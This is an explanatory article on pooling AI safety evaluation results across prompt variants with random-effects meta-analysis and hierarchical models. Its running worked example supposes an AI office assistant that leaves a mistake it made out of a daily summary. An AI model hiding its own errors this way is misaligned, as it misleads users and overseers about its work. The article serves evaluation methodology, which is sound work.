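# Pooling evidence across prompt variants in AI safety evaluations

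## Why one prompt is a sample of one

A safety evaluation tests how often an AI model does something harmful or untrustworthy, such as helping with a crime or deceiving a user. The evaluator sends the model a set of prompts (the texts it responds to), labels each response as acceptable or not, and reports a percentage. Developers consider these percentages when deciding whether to release a model, and safety standards draw on them too.

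Most evaluations put each question to the model in a single wording, but the model might have responded differently to some of the thousands of other possible wordings. Pooling across prompt variants is one proposed remedy. The evaluator writes several wordings of each question, treats the result from each wording as a small study, and combines the studies with the statistical methods that medical researchers use to combine clinical trials. Researchers disagree about whether this is the right remedy, and much of the disagreement is about what a percentage from one wording measures.

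### From a question to a percentage

AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, tests whether models' responses are unsafe in 12 hazard categories, including hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) re-analysed four models' responses to 36 of AILuminate's demonstration prompts and found a safe rate of 94%.

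An evaluator might test a model with a request for help getting into a neighbour's locked car. This request is an item, which means one question, request or scenario, identified by its content and not by its wording. The evaluator picked it from an endless stock of possible requests about theft. Each way of wording the item is a prompt variant. "How do I get into my neighbour's car without the key?" is one variant, "List the steps for opening a neighbour's locked car" is another, and a version in lower case with two spelling mistakes is a third. "I've locked myself out of my own car" belongs to a different item because it asks for something else.

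The model's response then depends partly on chance, because a language model draws each piece of text from a probability distribution. The same prompt can produce a refusal on one run and a list of tools on the next. Each further run of the same prompt is a repeat. Evaluators often set the "temperature", which controls this randomness, to zero. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* that responses can still vary at this setting because of how the hardware carries out its arithmetic. Messing adds that setting the temperature to zero hides a model's uncertainty without removing it.

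Finally, a judge, now often another language model, labels the response. If the response declines to help but mentions in passing which tools locksmiths use, one judge may label it safe and another unsafe. In the AILuminate data, the variation was concentrated in the 6% of cases that were borderline, where judges disagreed about whether a refusal was adequate.

The headline percentage averages over the choice of item, wording, run and judge. The evaluator could have made any of these choices differently without changing what the test was supposed to measure, and published work seldom shows how much difference that would have made. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) audited 628 research papers and found that fewer than one in four stated whether the evaluation was run more than once.

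The layers can differ greatly in size. Messing estimated that the choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the AILuminate average. Disagreement between judges over particular items added 16.7%, and differences between items within a hazard category added 20.8%. The wording of the judge's instructions accounted for less than 0.5% on its own, but some judges reacted to it more than others, which added 12.4%. Each item was a fixed pair of prompt and response, so these figures don't show whether the four models would have responded differently to reworded requests.

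### What more repeats buy

Suppose the evaluator runs the first wording of the car request 50 times and gets 5 harmful responses. The estimated rate is 10%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 4% to 21%. With 500 runs and 50 harmful responses, the interval shrinks to roughly 8–13%, and with 5,000 runs at the same rate, to 9–11%. But these intervals apply only to the first wording. If the misspelt version gets harmful responses 30% of the time, the 5,000 runs would not show it.

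The algebra is short. Let $\sigma_w^2$ be the variance of the true rate from wording to wording and $\sigma_r^2$ the variance from run to run. If the evaluator draws $V$ wordings at random from the range of interest and runs each one $R$ times, the variance of the average for this item is

$$\frac{\sigma_w^2}{V} + \frac{\sigma_r^2}{VR}.$$

The number of repeats appears only in the second term. With one wording, an unlimited number of repeats removes that term and leaves $\sigma_w^2$ exactly where it was. (The full formula in Messing has further terms of the same form for items, judges and their interactions.)

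Suppose the true rates average 10% across wordings, with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points. Estimating that average from 5,000 runs of one wording gives a standard error of 8 points, although an evaluator who ignores variation between wordings will report 0.4 points. Spreading 500 runs over 20 wordings reduces the standard error to about 2.2 points with a tenth as many runs.

Collecting more data can therefore make the reported interval less likely to contain the right value. Messing shows this with data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' responses. As the number of items grew, conventional 95% intervals contained the right value less often, because they narrowed around an estimate that the particular setup had shifted away from it. In Messing's safety and political-ideology examples, conventional standard errors were 53–70% smaller than those that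 counted every layer.

Anand found the same kind of ceiling for judges. On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions whose answers a judge scores on a scale, comparisons between systems under a single judge could not reach the customary reliability threshold of 0.8, however many questions were used. This was true even when the judge came from a panel of six current models. When the judge instead compared two responses side by side, the ceiling rose to 0.986 and one judge was enough. The algebra shows that a layer with only one level, whether one judge or one wording, will not average out, but whether the layer is large enough to matter has to be measured.

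### Dispositions, and three kinds of claim about them

Evaluators rarely care only about a model's response to a single prompt. They want to measure a disposition, meaning the model's tendency to behave in a certain way across a stated range of situations. A different range defines a different disposition. For example, a model's tendency to help with car theft across ordinary English requests is a different disposition from its tendency to help across requests in any language, including those from people working hard to defeat its safeguards. The rates for these two dispositions can be far apart and both be correct.

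Claims about a disposition also vary in strength. *Metastudies for robust tests of theory* (Baribault, Donkin and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes between effects that occur in some human participants, effects that hold on average, and effects that hold for everyone. The corresponding claims about a model are that it can do something, that it does it at a given rate, and that it does not do it.

A single wording can establish that a model can produce a harmful response, provided the response is correctly labelled. It doesn't matter how the evaluator found the prompt. To estimate a rate, the evaluator needs wordings that represent the stated range, because the rate is an average over that range. The linguist Angus Grieve-Smith warns more generally that a test of statistical significance means nothing without a representative sample. Establishing that a model does not produce harmful responses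 is harder still, because one counterexample refutes the claim, and a run of clean results can at most show that exceptions are uncommon among prompts like the ones tested.

A figure such as "94% safe" is expressed as a rate, but readers may take it for something stronger. If each item was tested with only one wording, even reading the figure as a rate assumes that other wordings would have given much the same result.

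### The same problem in psychology

Psychologists have faced this problem too. Suppose an experimenter times 50 people reading 20 nouns and 20 verbs to find out whether people read nouns faster. The standard analysis used to treat the people as a sample from a population, but the words as the only words of interest. Under that analysis, adding participants makes it more certain that people read these 20 nouns faster than these 20 verbs, but leaves open whether they read nouns in general faster than verbs. Herbert Clark's *The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* (1973) named the mistake. The remedy is to treat the words as a random effect too, that is, as draws from a larger population.

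The mistake can produce many false positives. Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated experiments in which no real difference existed. In extreme cases, tests that allowed for variation only among people, or only among words, found a difference at least ten times as often as they should have.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, applied Clark's argument to GSM-Symbolic, a well-known AI benchmark that takes 100 school mathematics problems and generates 50 versions of each by changing names and numbers. Its creators reported that 25 models consistently did worse on the new versions, and took this as a sign that the models could not really reason. Długosz and colleagues re-tested 20 of the models with an analysis that let each problem have its own difficulty, and found a statistically significant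 change in only 8. The new versions also contained larger numbers than the originals, and allowing for that removed the effect in 4 of the 8. Part of what had looked like sensitivity to surface form was therefore difficulty with harder arithmetic, and a rewrite that makes the arithmetic harder is no longer a variant of the same item.

Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book, extends the idea from words to every condition of a measurement. Shavelson and Webb (1981), in *Generalizability Theory*, quote its starting point, that a test score is "only one of many scores that might serve the same purpose". A different examiner, day or set of questions would have been equally acceptable. The theory calls each kind of condition that could have been different a facet. The quantity of interest is the universe score, the person's average over all the observations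 the decision maker would accept.

In one study that Shavelson and Webb describe, two interviewers each spoke to 20 survivors of a disaster, and two raters scored the interviews for psychiatric symptoms such as anxiety. Differences between survivors contributed a variance of 1.84, and differences in how particular survivors came across to the two interviewers contributed 1.82. Reliability, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.33 with one interviewer and one rater, and 0.56 with two of each. These figures imply that reliability with a single interviewer could not have exceeded about 0.50, even with an unlimited number of raters. Repeating one prompt wording thousands of times is much like adding raters while keeping one interviewer, because it doesn't reduce the error that comes from using only one wording.

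The theory leaves the choice of universe to the investigator. In an essay test, for example, the investigator decides which writing prompts and raters are admissible (Brennan, 1992, *Generalizability Theory*). Language model researchers already choose differently. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) treats plain prompts, prompts that ask for step-by-step reasoning and prompts that imitate document retrieval as samples from one universe of common strategies. Messing is stricter and requires variants to keep the same task, inserted content, answer format, level of reasoning and scoring method, since changing any of these may change what the test measures. The effect of wording might be large under the looser definition but small under the stricter one.

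Baribault and colleagues turned the theory into a way of designing experiments, which they call a metastudy. Researchers randomise every detail that the hypothesis treats as irrelevant, so they run many tiny experiments instead of one large one. Baribault and colleagues argue that, for testing whether an effect holds across designs, adding variations helps more than adding data points. They demonstrated the method by repeating an experiment on whether a cue that flashes by too quickly to notice can make people favour accuracy over speed. Six laboratories tested 346 participants and randomly chose new colours, symbols and timings for each block of trials, which produced up to 4,844 small experiments.

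The average effect on pointing accuracy was 3.36 mm, but its standard deviation across the small experiments was 6.46 mm, and about three-quarters of the experiments were better explained by no effect than by a positive one. The effect depended on timing and hardly at all on colours or symbols. The variation between experiments led the researchers to analyse the results further, and they found that the cue worked only in settings where participants could see it well enough to identify it at least 68% of the time. The average was therefore a poor description of both the settings where the cue was visible and those where it was not.

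### Treating variants as studies

Meta-analysis is the standard method for combining results that differ in this way. Suppose ten hospitals test the same drug and report ten different effects. Some of the disagreement is noise, because each hospital treated a limited number of patients, but some may reflect real differences, such as older patients or higher doses at one hospital. A meta-analysis uses the size of each study to work out how much the results would differ through noise alone, and attributes the rest to real differences between studies. It then reports an average effect and how much the true effects seem to vary around it.

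The pooling proposal treats each wording like a hospital running a trial and repeated runs like its patients, so real differences between studies correspond to real differences between wordings. Evaluators can avoid the bias that arises in medical research when journals publish mainly striking results, because they can plan all the variants in advance and report every one. But whereas hospitals run separate trials, the variants in an evaluation usually share the same items and the same judge, and a judge that mislabels a certain kind of response will do so under every wording.

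There are four competing views on how to handle prompt wording. Advocates of pooling treat the tested wordings as a sample from a larger population, so they think evaluators should report the average rate, the spread, and the range to expect from an untested wording. Others hold that apparent wording effects come largely from faulty scoring, and that with sound scoring any sensible wording will give about the same result. A third view, closer to security testing, is that only the worst wording matters, because an attacker needs just one phrasing that reliably produces harm. The fourth is that when behaviour varies widely with wording, the model has no single disposition of the kind the evaluator set out to measure, so an average over wordings does not estimate anything real.

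## Pooling prompt variants with a random-effects model

People who use an AI model write their own prompts, and almost none of them will use the exact wording that an evaluator tested. Advocates of pooling therefore want a safety evaluation to support claims about untested wordings, which requires knowing how much the model's behaviour changes from one wording to the next.

Current evaluations often don't account for variation between prompts. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of the cultural values that language models express, distinguishes variation between items, runs and prompts, but calculates its 95% intervals by resampling only the items. It treats rewording as out of scope, though it cites a study by Mizrahi and colleagues in which at least one pair of paraphrases produced negatively correlated model rankings on 15 of 25 tasks.

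Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter (2009), in *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis*, list three ways to treat study results that differ. The analyst can regard the results as unrelated, which rules out combining them. Alternatively, the analyst can explain the differences by known features of the studies, or regard the results as different but similar and estimate how much they differ. Evaluators who pool prompt variants usually take the third approach. Paraphrases of one request are similar enough that an evaluator can learn something about a sixth from the results of five, but obvious features seldom predict which paraphrase will produce the worst behaviour.

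DerSimonian and Laird (1986) proposed the standard method in *Meta-Analysis in Clinical Trials*. They examined eight published reviews of medical trials and found that most had averaged the trials without checking whether the treatment worked equally well in all of them. They then checked nine sets of trials from these reviews and found real differences in five. They proposed treating the trials as a sample from a population of possible trials, and estimating the mean and variance of the treatment effect across that population.

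The variance matters as much as the average. Higgins and colleagues compare a real data set of eight trials that agree closely with an invented one of 80 studies that disagree widely. A random-effects analysis gives both sets the same average and standard error, because the larger number of studies exactly offsets the larger disagreement. A doctor who saw only the averages could not tell the two sets apart, even though in the second the treatment helps in some studies and harms in others.

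### Six paraphrases of one scenario

Suppose an evaluator tests whether an AI office assistant hides its own mistakes. In one scenario, the assistant has sent an invoice to the wrong customer, and the user then asks for a summary of the day's work. The evaluator writes six paraphrases of the user's request, runs each 100 times, and counts the runs in which the assistant leaves out the mistake. The counts are 2, 5, 8, 12, 20 and 31.

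An evaluator who lumps the runs together gets 78 bad outcomes in 600, or 13.0%, with a 95% confidence interval of 10.3% to 15.7%. Only one of the six wordings had an observed rate inside that interval. The calculation treats every run as an independent draw at one fixed rate, so it doesn't account for differences between wordings.

The random-effects analysis begins by turning each count into a log-odds. If wording $i$ produced $x_i$ bad outcomes in $n_i$ runs, its log-odds and the approximate sampling variance are

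$$y_i = \ln\frac{x_i}{n_i - x_i}, \qquad v_i = \frac{1}{x_i} + \frac{1}{n_i - x_i}.$$

DerSimonian and Laird compared a treatment group with a control group in each trial, but here each wording has only one rate. Medical researchers pool single rates in the same way. *Studies of the symptom dyspnoea*, a review of how common breathlessness is and what causes it, used the log-odds scale because most of its proportions were below 0.2 or above 0.8. Log-odds have no upper or lower limit, so a bell curve fitted to them cannot imply a rate below zero.

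| Wording | Bad outcomes in 100 runs | Log-odds | Sampling variance | Common-effect weight | Random-effects weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | −3.89 | 0.510 | 3% | 12% |
| B | 5 | −2.94 | 0.211 | 8% | 16% |
| C | 8 | −2.44 | 0.136 | 12% | 17% |
| D | 12 | −1.99 | 0.095 | 17% | 18% |
| E | 20 | −1.39 | 0.063 | 26% | 19% |
| F | 31 | −0.80 | 0.047 | 34% | 19% |

The choice of scale affects what counts as a large difference. Moving from 0.1% to 1% changes the log-odds by 2.3, and moving from 30% to 80% changes them by 2.2, though most readers would find the second change far bigger. DerSimonian and Laird note that an effect that is constant on one scale generally varies on another. They expected this to cause trouble mainly when rates vary widely or all lie close to zero or one, and they suggest running the analysis on both scales in those cases. This advice is often relevant to evaluations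 of serious misbehaviour, because the rates are often close to zero.

### Estimating the variance between wordings

Under a common-effect model, all six wordings share one true log-odds and differ only through sampling noise. The best estimate is then an average in which each wording has weight $w_i = 1/v_i$:

$$\bar{y} = \frac{\sum w_i y_i}{\sum w_i}.$$

For the six paraphrases this gives −1.61, or a rate of 16.6%. That rate is higher than the lumped rate of 13.0% because, at these rates, the sampling variance on the log-odds scale shrinks as bad outcomes become more common. Wording F therefore gets about eleven times the weight of wording A, even though the evaluator ran both equally often.

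Cochran's Q measures whether the wordings disagree by more than noise would produce:

$$Q = \sum w_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2.$$

If all $k$ wordings had the same true rate, Q would be about $k-1$, its degrees of freedom. Here $k-1$ is 5 and Q is 40.1. Noise alone would produce a Q that large less than once in a million tries. The common-effect model therefore does not fit, and its 16.6% estimate does not describe anything of interest.

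The random-effects model lets each wording have its own true log-odds $\theta_i$. These vary around a mean $\mu$ with variance $\tau^2$, the between-prompt variance:

$$y_i = \theta_i + e_i, \qquad \theta_i = \mu + \delta_i, \qquad \operatorname{var}(\delta_i) = \tau^2.$$

DerSimonian and Laird estimate $\tau^2$ from the amount by which Q exceeds its expected value under pure noise. A scaling factor converts the excess into a variance:

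$$\hat\tau^2 = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{Q-(k-1)}{\sum w_i - \sum w_i^2 / \sum w_i}\right\}.$$

The numerator is 35.1 and the denominator is 47.4, so $\hat\tau^2$ is 0.74 and $\hat\tau$ is 0.86. A wording one standard deviation worse than the middle one therefore has about 2.4 times the odds of a bad outcome.

The same two ingredients give the statistic that papers quote most often:

$$I^2 = \frac{Q-(k-1)}{Q}.$$

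Its value here is 87.5%, meaning that sampling noise accounts for only about an eighth of the observed variation between the wordings.

### The pooled rate

Each wording gets a new weight, $w_i^* = 1/(v_i + \hat\tau^2)$. Because $\hat\tau^2$ is larger than any of the sampling variances, the weights are now more even, ranging from 12% to 19%. The weighted average of the log-odds is $\hat\mu = -2.11$, or a rate of 10.8%.

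DerSimonian and Laird's standard error for this average is $1/\sqrt{\sum w_i^*}$, which is 0.386. Combined with the usual multiplier of 1.96, it gives a 95% interval of 5.4% to 20.6%. That is too narrow for six wordings, because the calculation treats $\hat\tau^2$ as if it were the known true value. The Hartung-Knapp method keeps the same average but takes the standard error from the scatter actually observed around it,

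$$\widehat{\operatorname{var}}(\hat\mu) = \frac{\sum w_i^* (y_i - \hat\mu)^2}{(k-1)\sum w_i^*},$$

and replaces 1.96 with the corresponding value from a t-distribution with $k-1$ degrees of freedom. For six wordings the standard error becomes 0.432 and the multiplier 2.57, and the interval widens to between 3.9% and 27%.

IntHout, Ioannidis and Borm (2014), in *The Hartung-Knapp-Sidik-Jonkman method for random effects meta-analysis is straightforward*, compared the two intervals in simulations where the treatment had no average effect, so only 5% of analyses should have found one. With five equally large trials whose true effects differed, the older method found a false effect in 5.7–12.7% of analyses and Hartung-Knapp in 4.7–5.5%. When one trial was ten times the size of the others, even the Hartung-Knapp rate could nearly double. They also re-analysed 689 real meta-analyses, and a quarter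 of the findings that were significant under the older method were no longer significant under Hartung-Knapp. Unlike a medical reviewer, an evaluator of prompts can avoid the problem of unequal trial sizes by giving every wording the same number of runs.

The figure of 10.8% is the rate under the median wording. The model's distribution is symmetric on the log-odds scale, so half of all wordings lie below $\hat\mu$ and half above, and this remains true after converting to percentages. The average rate over all wordings is higher, about 13.5%, because the conversion spreads out the wordings above the median more than those below. A wording one standard deviation above $\hat\mu$ has a rate of 22.3%, which is 11.5 points more than the median, while a wording one standard deviation below has a rate of 4.9%, only 5.9 points less. If users picked wordings at random from this population, about 135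 of every 1,000 runs would end badly, so an evaluator who wants to predict the number of incidents should report the average rather than the median.

The average is close to the 13.0% from lumping the runs. When each wording has the same number of runs, lumping gives a sensible average but too narrow an interval. A simpler way to fix much of this is to treat the six percentages as six observations, ignoring the 600 runs behind them, which gives 13.0% with an interval of 1.7% to 24.3%. The random-effects model also separates real differences between wordings from noise, which makes it possible to forecast the result for a new wording.

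### The range for a new wording

The Hartung-Knapp interval describes uncertainty about the middle of the population of wordings. A developer may care more about the next wording that a user types. Higgins and colleagues call predictive distributions potentially the most relevant result of a random-effects analysis, and they propose a simple approximate interval for the true effect in a new study:

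$$\hat\mu \pm t_{k-2}\sqrt{\hat\tau^2 + \operatorname{SE}(\hat\mu)^2}.$$

The term $\hat\tau^2$ accounts for differences between wordings, and the squared standard error accounts for uncertainty in the estimated mean. With DerSimonian and Laird's standard error and a t multiplier of 2.78 for 4 degrees of freedom, the prediction interval runs from 0.9% to 63%. After 600 runs, the evaluator can conclude little about an untested paraphrase except that its rate is probably not close to 100%.

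Part of this width comes from real variation between wordings and part from having only six of them. The dyspnoea review used a rougher formula, the pooled log-odds plus or minus $2\hat\tau$, which ignores uncertainty in the estimates of $\mu$ and $\tau$. It would give about 2% to 40% for the six paraphrases. With 20 wordings and the same estimates, the fuller formula would give 1.9% to 44%, so adding wordings would remove most of the avoidable width. The rest reflects real variation in the model's behaviour, which more data would not reduce. The dyspnoea reviewers also refused to pool whenever a prediction interval was wider than 10 percentage points. Under their rule, an evaluator would publish the six rates separately, without an overall figure.

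Six wordings are too few to test the assumptions behind the prediction interval. *When should meta‐analysis avoid making hidden normality assumptions?* describes the switch to $k-2$ degrees of freedom as an ad hoc adjustment for the uncertainty in $\hat\tau^2$, and stresses that the formula depends on a normal distribution of true effects. If some wordings almost always trigger a refusal and the rest almost never do, a normal distribution would wrongly predict many new wordings with refusal rates in between. *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis* adds that an interval can call for caution even when its coverage is right on average. A method can average 95% coverage over many meta-analyses while its interval in any one of them covers much more or much less than 95% of the true effects.

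Statisticians also differ on what the population is. DerSimonian and Laird describe the studies as a sample, but Higgins and colleagues think it is a mistake to treat them as a random one, since researchers design each study in light of earlier results. They prefer to base the model on exchangeability, the judgement that nothing known beforehand makes one study's effect likely to be larger than another's. An evaluator could actually draw prompt wordings at random from a defined source, though few do. Whether a set of paraphrases is a fair sample is a separate question from how to pool the results.

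### I² is a proportion

I² is the share of the observed variation that noise does not explain, so reducing the noise raises I² even if the real differences stay the same. *Reflections on the I-squared index for measuring inconsistency in meta-analysis* (Higgins and López-López, 2025) reports that people frequently misread I² as an absolute amount of variation.

The six paraphrases show this. Suppose the evaluator runs each wording 1,000 times instead of 100 and observes the same rates. Every sampling variance falls to a tenth, Q rises tenfold to 401, and I² rises from 87.5% to 98.8%. But $\hat\tau$ only rises from 0.86 to 0.91, because the estimator subtracts less sampling noise, and the prediction interval is still about 0.7% to 63%. The extra 5,400 runs make the evaluator more certain that the wordings differ, but they barely change the forecast for a new wording.

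Rücker, Schwarzer and colleagues (2008), in *Undue reliance on I2 in assessing heterogeneity may mislead*, ran the equivalent experiment on a medical meta-analysis. When they simulated larger and larger versions of the same trials, I² rose rapidly to nearly 100% while the estimated $\tau^2$ stayed the same on average. They saw a similar pattern across 157 real meta-analyses, and they recommend deciding whether to pool based on how clinically important the differences between trials are.

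I² can be high even when the differences between wordings are too small to matter. If six wordings have rates spread evenly between 9% and 11%, and each is run 20,000 times, I² is about 92%. That is higher than for the six paraphrases whose rates ran from 2% to 31%, although $\tau$ is only about 0.08. This situation is common with language models because repeated runs cost far less than medical trials. Q has the same weakness, and it is more extreme because Q has no upper limit. *A meta-analysis on the performance of machine-learning based language models* (2025), which pooled 20 studies of software that classifies the sentiment of texts, reports a Q of 518,042. Chance cannot explain that much disagreement, but a reader cannot work out from this figure whether accuracy varies by two points or by twenty.

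For a safety evaluation, therefore, $\tau$ and the prediction interval should come first. I² is still useful for checking whether the evaluator did enough runs to detect differences between wordings. If I² is near zero with only 20 runs per wording, the wordings may agree, or noise may be hiding their differences.

### Zero counts and small sets of wordings

The classical formulas fail when a wording produces no bad outcomes, because the logarithm of zero and $1/0$ are undefined. The usual fix is to add 0.5 to both counts, as IntHout and colleagues did for trials without events, but this can have odd consequences in a safety evaluation.

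If wording A had produced 0 bad outcomes instead of 2, the pooled median rate would rise from 10.8% to 11.4%, even though the model had behaved better, and $\hat\tau$ would fall from 0.86 to 0.83, even though the observed rates were further apart. This happens because the corrected count gives wording A a sampling variance of 2.0, four times what it was before, and its weight drops from 12% to 6%. The correction also makes the result depend on the number of runs, so zero in 100 becomes a rate of 0.5% and zero in 1,000 becomes 0.05%.

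The problem is worse if all six wordings produce zero bad outcomes in 100 runs each, which is what a developer hopes for. Their corrected log-odds are then identical, so Q and $\hat\tau$ are both zero. The Hartung-Knapp interval depends on the scatter between wordings, so it shrinks to a single point at 0.5%, even though that value comes from the correction.

*A re-evaluation of the ‘quantile approximation method’ for random effects meta-analysis* explains that the standard method estimates each study's sampling variance from the data but then treats it as fixed and known, which works only if each study is large enough. For rare behaviour, a study is large only if it contains many bad outcomes, so 1,000 runs with one failure is a small study. Higgins and colleagues recommend that analysts who have the raw counts model them directly with binomial distributions. Analysts who do this don't need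 to add a constant to counts of zero.

Długosz and colleagues re-analysed GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark of reworded mathematics problems, by fitting a logistic model with random effects to the individual right and wrong answers. They also repeated the analysis under other prompt formats. With a plain natural-language prompt, they report a significant difference between original and new problems for only two models. One of these was phi-2, whose accuracy fell from 45% to 37% (p = 0.021, or 0.147 after correction for the number of tests). The prompt format therefore influenced a conclusion about whether models cope with rewritten problems. Analysts can also fit these models with Bayesian methods, which include the uncertainty about $\tau$ in the final intervals.

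Better modelling of the counts does not solve the separate problem of having few wordings. The evaluator learns about $\tau$ only from the differences between wordings, so six wordings give six data points. Higgins and colleagues mention a way to calculate a confidence interval for $\tau^2$ from a random-effects version of Q. For the six paraphrases, this method gives an interval for $\tau$ of 0.5 to 2.7. At the lower end, a typical bad wording has 1.7 times the odds of the median one, and at the upper end about 14 times.

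With two or three wordings, Q sometimes falls below $k-1$ by chance. The estimate $\hat\tau^2$ is then set to zero, and the analysis reduces to the common-effect model it was meant to replace. The multiplier for the prediction interval is 12.7 with three wordings, and with two the formula gives no interval. IntHout and colleagues advise extra caution with five or fewer studies of very unequal size, and warn that even the Hartung-Knapp interval may then be too narrow. *Random Effects* (2014), an article in the *Annals of Internal Medicine*, argues more broadly against using the DerSimonian-Laird estimator by default, because it can lead to wrong conclusions. It recommends looking for the likely sources of variation and using estimates with more accurate confidence limits.

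### Agent configurations and datasets as studies

AI researchers have begun to apply these methods, mostly to layers other than wording. The largest example concerns software agents, language models that fix bugs in code by running tools over many steps. Researchers look for behaviors that predict success, such as testing the code after changing it, but usually study one agent or a few similar ones. In *Same Signal, Different Semantics*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 64,380 runs from 126 configurations, each pairing a language model with a framework that supplies its tools and workflow.

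Ma and colleagues treated each configuration as one study and measured how strongly a behaviour was associated with solving the task, on a scale from −1 to 1. They then calculated Q and I² across configurations. They decided against a single regression on all 64,380 runs because it would have mixed up what happens within a configuration with the differences between configurations. An evaluator who lumps together the runs from all prompt wordings likewise mixes up what happens within a wording with the differences between wordings.

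Error rate, the share of steps that ended in an error message, had a pooled association with success of almost exactly zero (0.006). Of the individual configurations, 47 did better when they made fewer errors and 48 did better when they made more. For the number of steps, the pooled association was 0.32, and shorter runs went with success in 111 configurations and with failure in only 4. Yet I² was 69% for error rate and 91% for the number of steps. Ranking the two findings by I² would therefore make the one for error rate seem more consistent, even though the configurations were almost evenly split on its direction. For this reason, Ma and colleagues print the number of configurations on each side next to every I². The equivalent for prompt variants is to publish the result for each wording.

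Ma and colleagues also tried to explain why the effect of run length differed between configurations. The framework accounted for 64% of the true variance, and the family of the language model for 10%. But with 43 frameworks and at most 119 usable configurations, such percentages come out high by chance. When they shuffled the framework labels at random, the labels still accounted for 33% on average, and the share explained by the real labels exceeded the level expected from shuffling for only seven of 13 behaviours. An evaluator who tries to explain the results of 20 paraphrases by their length, politeness and grammar will have the same problem.

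The study has limits as a model for prompt evaluations. Ma and colleagues label behaviours "universal" if I² is below 25% and "configuration-specific" if it is 75% or higher, but these labels would change with the number of runs per configuration. All configurations also worked on tasks from the same benchmark, so their sampling errors violate the independence that the formulas require. Paraphrases tested on the same items have this problem too. Frameworks also differ far more than paraphrases do, so the results show how to do the analysis but not how large wording effects are.

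Two other papers from 2026 use prediction intervals across datasets. Davis (2026), in *Bayesian Complete-Pooling in Cross-Subject Classification for Motor Imagery Electroencephalogram*, compared two kinds of software for reading imagined hand movements from brain signals, on 20 datasets. The Bayesian kind gave better calibrated probabilities on average, with a change in calibration error of −0.0015 (Hartung-Knapp interval −0.0029 to −0.0001). Q was unremarkable and I² was only 29%, but the prediction interval ran from −0.0047 to 0.0018, so the Bayesian version might well do worse on the next dataset. Davis treats the finding as exploratory, partly because it lost significance in 11 of 20 re-analyses that each left out one dataset.

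*Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (Piccolo, De Nicolò et al., 2026) tested whether AI systems without special training can recognise emotions in social-media posts as well as systems trained on the dataset in question. On ten datasets, Jev, which had no special training, scored 0.011 lower on average, on a quality scale from 0 to 1. The difference varied across datasets, with a $\tau$ of 0.085. The prediction interval for a new dataset ran from −0.22 to 0.20, so either approach could win by a wide margin even though the average difference was small.

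The same paper shows how a claim can hold for the tested cases but not for the population. Jev beat one set of systems trained on other datasets by 0.083 on average, with an interval of 0.063 to 0.102 when Piccolo and colleagues treated the eight datasets in that comparison as the only ones of interest. When they treated the datasets as a sample, the advantage was no longer significant and the prediction interval ran from −0.13 to 0.29. They describe such results as holding "on our datasets", and call a result generalisable only if the random-effects analysis also supports it.

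Piccolo and colleagues also ran every untrained system with four wordings of the question, but entered only the average into the meta-analysis and reported the spread separately. The standard deviation across wordings was about 0.01 for the three best systems and 0.073 for Qwen3.5-2B, a small general-purpose model. Piccolo and colleagues acknowledge that four wordings are a small sample of the possible ones. With only four, a prediction interval for a fifth wording would have needed a multiplier of 4.3.

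## Hierarchical Bayesian models for prompts, items and repeats

The six paraphrases all describe one scenario, an assistant that sent an invoice to the wrong customer. A real evaluation has dozens or hundreds of scenarios, each with a few wordings and a few runs of each wording. Most scenarios have too few wordings to give a usable estimate of τ on their own, and lumping them together would hide which ones cause trouble. A hierarchical model, also called a multilevel or mixed model, estimates the variation among scenarios, wordings and runs at the same time.

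In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025), participants wrote prompts based on statements that signal suicide risk, so a chatbot's response could depend on the statement, the participant who wrote the prompt, or both. The analysis includes a random effect for each statement and another for each participant, and estimates how often responses have a given feature across statements and participants in general.

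### One equation for items and wordings

Suppose an evaluator puts every item $i$ into every template $j$ and runs each combination $n_{ij}$ times. If $x_{ij}$ of the runs end badly, the model is

$$x_{ij} \sim \text{Binomial}(n_{ij},\, p_{ij}), \qquad \ln\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = \mu + a_i + b_j + c_{ij}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall mean on the log-odds scale. The item effect $a_i$ is higher for requests that the AI model handles badly under any template, and the variant effect $b_j$ is higher for templates that make bad outcomes more likely on every item. The interaction $c_{ij}$ covers effects specific to one item in one template. These three effects come from normal distributions with mean zero and variances $\sigma_a^2$, $\tau^2$ and $\sigma_c^2$, respectively. Repeats need no separate term, because the binomial distribution already describes run-to-run variation.

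Items and templates are crossed in this design, since every item appears in every template. Repeats are nested, since each run belongs to one item-template combination. If the evaluator instead writes separate paraphrases for each item, the wordings are also nested within items. The third paraphrase of the invoice scenario then shares no template with the third paraphrase of another scenario, and the analysis can estimate only the sum of $\tau^2$ and $\sigma_c^2$. Milletarì and Kundu (2026) describe this kind of hierarchy in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, with samples nested within instances and instances within scenarios.

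The evaluator must also decide which effects to treat as random. Messing treats item and prompt-variant effects as random, because the result should apply to other items and variants the evaluator might have drawn. Judge models and temperatures get fixed effects, because evaluators usually choose them deliberately and don't want to generalise beyond them.

The three variances affect different claims. With $I$ items and $V$ templates, and enough repeats to make sampling noise negligible, the variance of the average log-odds is

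$$\frac{\sigma_a^2}{I} + \frac{\tau^2}{V} + \frac{\sigma_c^2}{IV}.$$

With 50 items, 5 templates, and standard deviations of 1.5 for items, 0.3 for templates and 1.0 for interactions, the three terms contribute 0.045, 0.018 and 0.004 to the variance of the average. The template term is over four times as large as the interaction term, although its standard deviation is less than a third as large, because a bad template shifts all 50 items together while the interactions mostly cancel out. They don't cancel out for a user who sends one request in one new wording, and there the interaction contributes eleven times as much variance as the template. An AI model can therefore have a stable overall rate while individual requests flip between refusal and compliance when someone rewords them.

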